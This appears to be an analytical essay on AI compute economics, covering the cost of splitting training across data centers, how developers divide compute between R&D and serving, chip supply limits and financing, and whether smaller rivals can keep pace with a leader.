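Failures, data exchange and distance all reduce the useful work that each added chip contributes. For smaller rivals to keep up with a leader that has far more chips, these losses would have to cancel out the work the extra chips add. Most of the leader's work would also have to run as one tightly linked job, because chips on separate jobs hardly slow one another down.

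### When splitting the work pays

Suppose a developer has filled one site and builds more capacity elsewhere, equal to a fraction a of the original. If splitting the work between sites costs a fraction p of all output, the developer's total output, relative to the original site alone, is

(1 − p) × (1 + a)

Splitting pays when this is greater than 1, which means

a > p / (1 − p)

| Loss from splitting | Extra capacity needed to break even | Example |
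|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | Nvidia's test between Chicago and Ashburn |
| 20% | 25% | Illustration |
| 33% | 50% | Epoch AI's estimate for DiLoCo with eight sites |

Eight equal sites have 700% more capacity than one, or 14 times the extra capacity that the last row requires.

The rule compares several sites with the original site alone, but one site with the same total capacity would do better still. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* takes the push for giant data centers as a sign that splitting training across sites substantially reduces efficiency, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

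The same reasoning applies to two competing projects. A leader with twice a rival's chips does

2 × leader's efficiency / rival's efficiency

times as much work. If the leader loses 20% and the rival nothing, the leader still does 1.6 times as much. Its advantage disappears only if its chips become half as efficient as the rival's.

A small difference in efficiency can erase a narrow lead in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind 1.58 million. If both figures are right, OpenAI would lose its lead if its chips were about 9% less efficient than DeepMind's. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that DeepMind may already have been ahead.

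A single job could lose half or more of its chips' potential work. With ten-minute restarts and one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, a conventional job on two million chips would do only 13% more work than a job on one million. At the latency wall, extra chips would add nothing to the job. But a leader with two million chips can run two jobs of a million each, and each would do as much work as the only job of a rival with one million chips. The leader's extra chips are wasted only if the size of the largest training run is all that matters.

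### Where the computing power goes

Public estimates suggest that the largest runs are a small part of AI companies' spending on computing. The figures below come from Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI, its breakdown of three other developers, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). A final run is one that produces a released model. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers.

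| Company and period | R&D | Serving customers | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Unknown |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

The last column is based on twelve months of spending for MiniMax and Z.ai, a longer period than for OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from press reports, while the two Chinese companies published theirs when they listed on the stock exchange.

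OpenAI's final training runs accounted for about 7% of its computing spending in 2024. Most of its R&D money went to experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between R&D and serving customers.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

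None of these estimates separates out reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu include it in the final run if it helped produce a released model, and they assume it uses chips less than half as efficiently as pretraining. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI could only guess that the added training used 1% to 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. That share may have risen a lot since.

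A growing fleet does not always lead to a larger final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's R&D spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The title's forecast that GPT-6 would probably not use less compute than GPT-4.5 was correct. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, while Epoch AI's upper estimate for GPT-4.5 is 100,000 H100s running for 165 days, or 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

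### How much has to be in one system

The annual share understates the size of the system a final run needs, because the run lasts only a few months. If a three-month run used 7% of a year's computing, it would occupy 28% of a fleet of constant size during those months.

Training GPT-4.5 probably used at least a fifth of OpenAI's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, likely between May and September 2024. OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the start of that year and 386,000 at the end. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, it had the equivalent of about 200,000 in the middle of the year, and the run would have used between 20% and 50% of it.

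Some developers have single sites large enough for that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that New Carlisle had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, or 39% of the 1.19 million that Anthropic used. OpenAI's largest site, Fairwater Atlanta, had about 370,000, and OpenAI shared it with Microsoft. That is at most 21% of OpenAI's total, so a run that needed 28% would have had to use two sites or take longer.

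The rest of the work needs fast links only within much smaller groups of chips:

| Work | What needs fast links |
|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | All the chips in the job |
| Experiments | The chips within each experiment |
| Reinforcement learning | The chips that update the weights, and each copy of the model that writes answers |
| Serving customers | The chips that run one copy of the model, often a single rack |

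A big site is useful even to a developer that never gives all of it to one job, because it can run many experiments at once, including large ones. Lee calculated in December 2025 that Fairwater Atlanta could complete about 70 training runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's own training took.

Anthropic already uses software that assigns its workloads to four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, across several cloud providers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic says this took years of investment to build, so using scattered chips requires extra engineering as well as wasting some chip time.

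If splitting slows only a share w of the work, the average loss is w × p, and the break-even rule becomes

a > wp / (1 − wp)

For p = 20%:

| Share of work that splitting slows | Average loss | Extra capacity needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (OpenAI's final runs over a year) | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 28% (the same runs packed into three months) | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 11% |
| 100% | 20% | 25% |

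Even these losses are avoidable if the final run fits at the largest site and the developer moves only other work elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning is the least certain part. It should be easier to distribute than pretraining, but Erdil told the publication Transformer that researchers understand the new methods less well.

### The largest site against the world total

Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first covers everything installed at the site and should be compared with growth in everything installed worldwide.

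Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. If quarterly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will grow 2.7-fold in 2026, to about 53 million. On these trends, the largest site's share of the world total grows by only about 10% to 25% a year.

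Not all the chips sold are running yet. If they take three months to install, about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025.

| End of 2025 | H100 equivalents | Share of operating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Largest site (New Carlisle) | 0.47 million | 3% |
| Used by Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Used by Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Used by OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
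| Used by the five leading developers together | 6.1 million | 38% |
| Owned by Google | About 4 million | 25% |

The five developers are the three in the table plus Meta's AI lab and SpaceX. With a six-month delay, only about 12 million would have been running, and OpenAI's share would be 15%.

So OpenAI was using nearly four times as much computing power as any one site contained. The limits on the size of a site had not stopped projects from growing much larger than a single site.

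These shares have probably risen since. Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2 is the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. The growth rates above imply that the equivalent of about 42 million H100s will be running worldwide at the end of 2026, and Colossus 2 would be 3.5% of that total. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it quadrupled again in 2026, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 7 million H100s, or a sixth of the total.

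### Owning chips and using them

DeepMind's 10% is smaller than Google's 25% because Google rents much of its capacity to other companies and uses more of it for advertising and other services. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little.

A project can grow faster by renting computing power than by building its own sites. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The largest site in the world therefore serves at least two competing projects, and its size does not show how much computing power either one has.

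The disadvantage of using another company's chips is that the owner may want them back. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its suppliers, which also compete with it, could put their own needs first. Forlini reports that Anthropic is now arranging to lease its own data centers, which partners will build and run.

### Whether the largest systems will keep growing

Researchers at Epoch AI generally expect developers to overcome the engineering limits, from hardware failures to the distance between sites. The latency wall is an exception, but it applies only to training runs far larger than today's. The theoretical case for overcoming the other limits is strong, although nobody has demonstrated training at the scale of Epoch AI's 10 GW design.

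Some analysts on internet forums expect the largest training systems to grow more slowly after 2026. By their count, the biggest systems used about 22 MW in 2022, 150 MW in 2024 and 900 MW in 2026, roughly a sixfold increase every two years. At that rate, the biggest would use about 5 GW in 2028, but they expect about 2 GW. They argue that a company planning a much larger run would want to build a larger site, so that it could still choose between training methods. Much of the planned capacity is instead for serving customers and running smaller experiments.

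Known construction plans support the 2 GW figure. They also suggest that the largest site's share of world capacity may stop rising. In Epoch AI's June 2026 list, the largest site at the start of 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. That is 2.5 times what Colossus 2 has now, but at recent growth rates the world total would roughly triple in the 14 months until then. The list may omit some sites that will open by that date.

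Slower growth at individual sites would still not cap a project's computing power. The forum analysts themselves accept that developers could train across several sites if the links were fast enough.

### Other reasons rivals may keep up

Smaller developers can keep up even if engineering problems don't slow the leader, because they can learn from its work. Denain and Wu point out that a follower who knows which ideas succeed can skip much of the exploration. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio of final training runs to total R&D computing, repeating only the final runs would take about a tenth of the original R&D computing budget. A follower would need more than that, since it would still have to run some experiments of its own.

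The evidence for such savings is mixed. MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as one would expect of a follower. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share would also be about 12% without a set of video models that made up about 40% of its final-run spending.

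Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* argues that a company will find it hard to keep a market advantage without improving its models, because the leading models have only a small lead. Capabilities that first appear in the best models are likely to be widely available in less than a year. On this view, a leader has to keep spending to stay ahead, even if all its chips work perfectly.

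Scale may also help the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a shortage of chips pushes smaller developers to find more efficient methods, but that testing whether a method works at large scale takes a lot of computing power, so a company with more chips can test more methods.

This could matter far more if AI systems do the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. If more computing power can speed up research in this way, a large lead could grow. The work would mostly be experiments and agents running in parallel, so limits on the size of one training job would do little to slow the leader, though steps that must happen in sequence still could.

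Few companies could lead in any case. Transformer cites research suggesting that only around a dozen own enough data center capacity to train frontier models, even if they spread training across several locations. This doesn't show that one project will dominate. At the end of 2025, the top two used similar amounts of computing power, and Anthropic used two thirds as much as OpenAI.

### Chip supply and money

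A project cannot use more AI chips than exist, however well its sites work together. OpenAI had 11% of the operating total, so it could have grown at most ninefold by taking over everyone else's chips. After that, it could have grown only as fast as the world's stock of chips.

Epoch AI expects this to become a practical limit within a few years, because the top developers have been growing faster than the industry. In its example, two companies together start out using 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

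From then on, they could keep quadrupling their computing power each year only if world spending on AI chips and data centers more than doubled annually. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. It does not predict a sudden stop, because even constant spending would add chips every year, and chips would keep improving.

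For now, chips seem scarcer than money, at least for the leading developers. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year, which suggests buyers with enough money were competing for too few chips. Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand according to Mowshowitz, describes the market for computing power as "intensely competitive" in its prospectus.

Anthropic's commitments are much larger than that. Forlini puts them at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. The higher figure may include up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceX and $125.2 billion in lease payments for Anthropic's own data centers, which together about equal the difference between the two estimates. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $11.6 billion. At that rate, it would take about 24 years to spend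 even the lower amount, but the contracts run for one to 20 years, so the company is counting on rapid growth.

Lenders have accepted the risk so far. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* concluded from Anthropic's deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Institutional investors provide the money, and suppliers such as Broadcom and Google make repayment more dependable. The suppliers' backing moves part of the risk to companies whose own funds are under pressure. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

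OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, ten more gigawatts would cost about $380 billion. That is nearly a fifth of two years of global spending on AI infrastructure at the 2026 rate.

Money is more likely to become the main constraint later, though it could happen sooner if revenue falls short of what lenders expect. A shortage of money or chips would not necessarily help smaller rivals. When chips are scarce, a company that can sign a long contract reserves capacity that others can then no longer rent.
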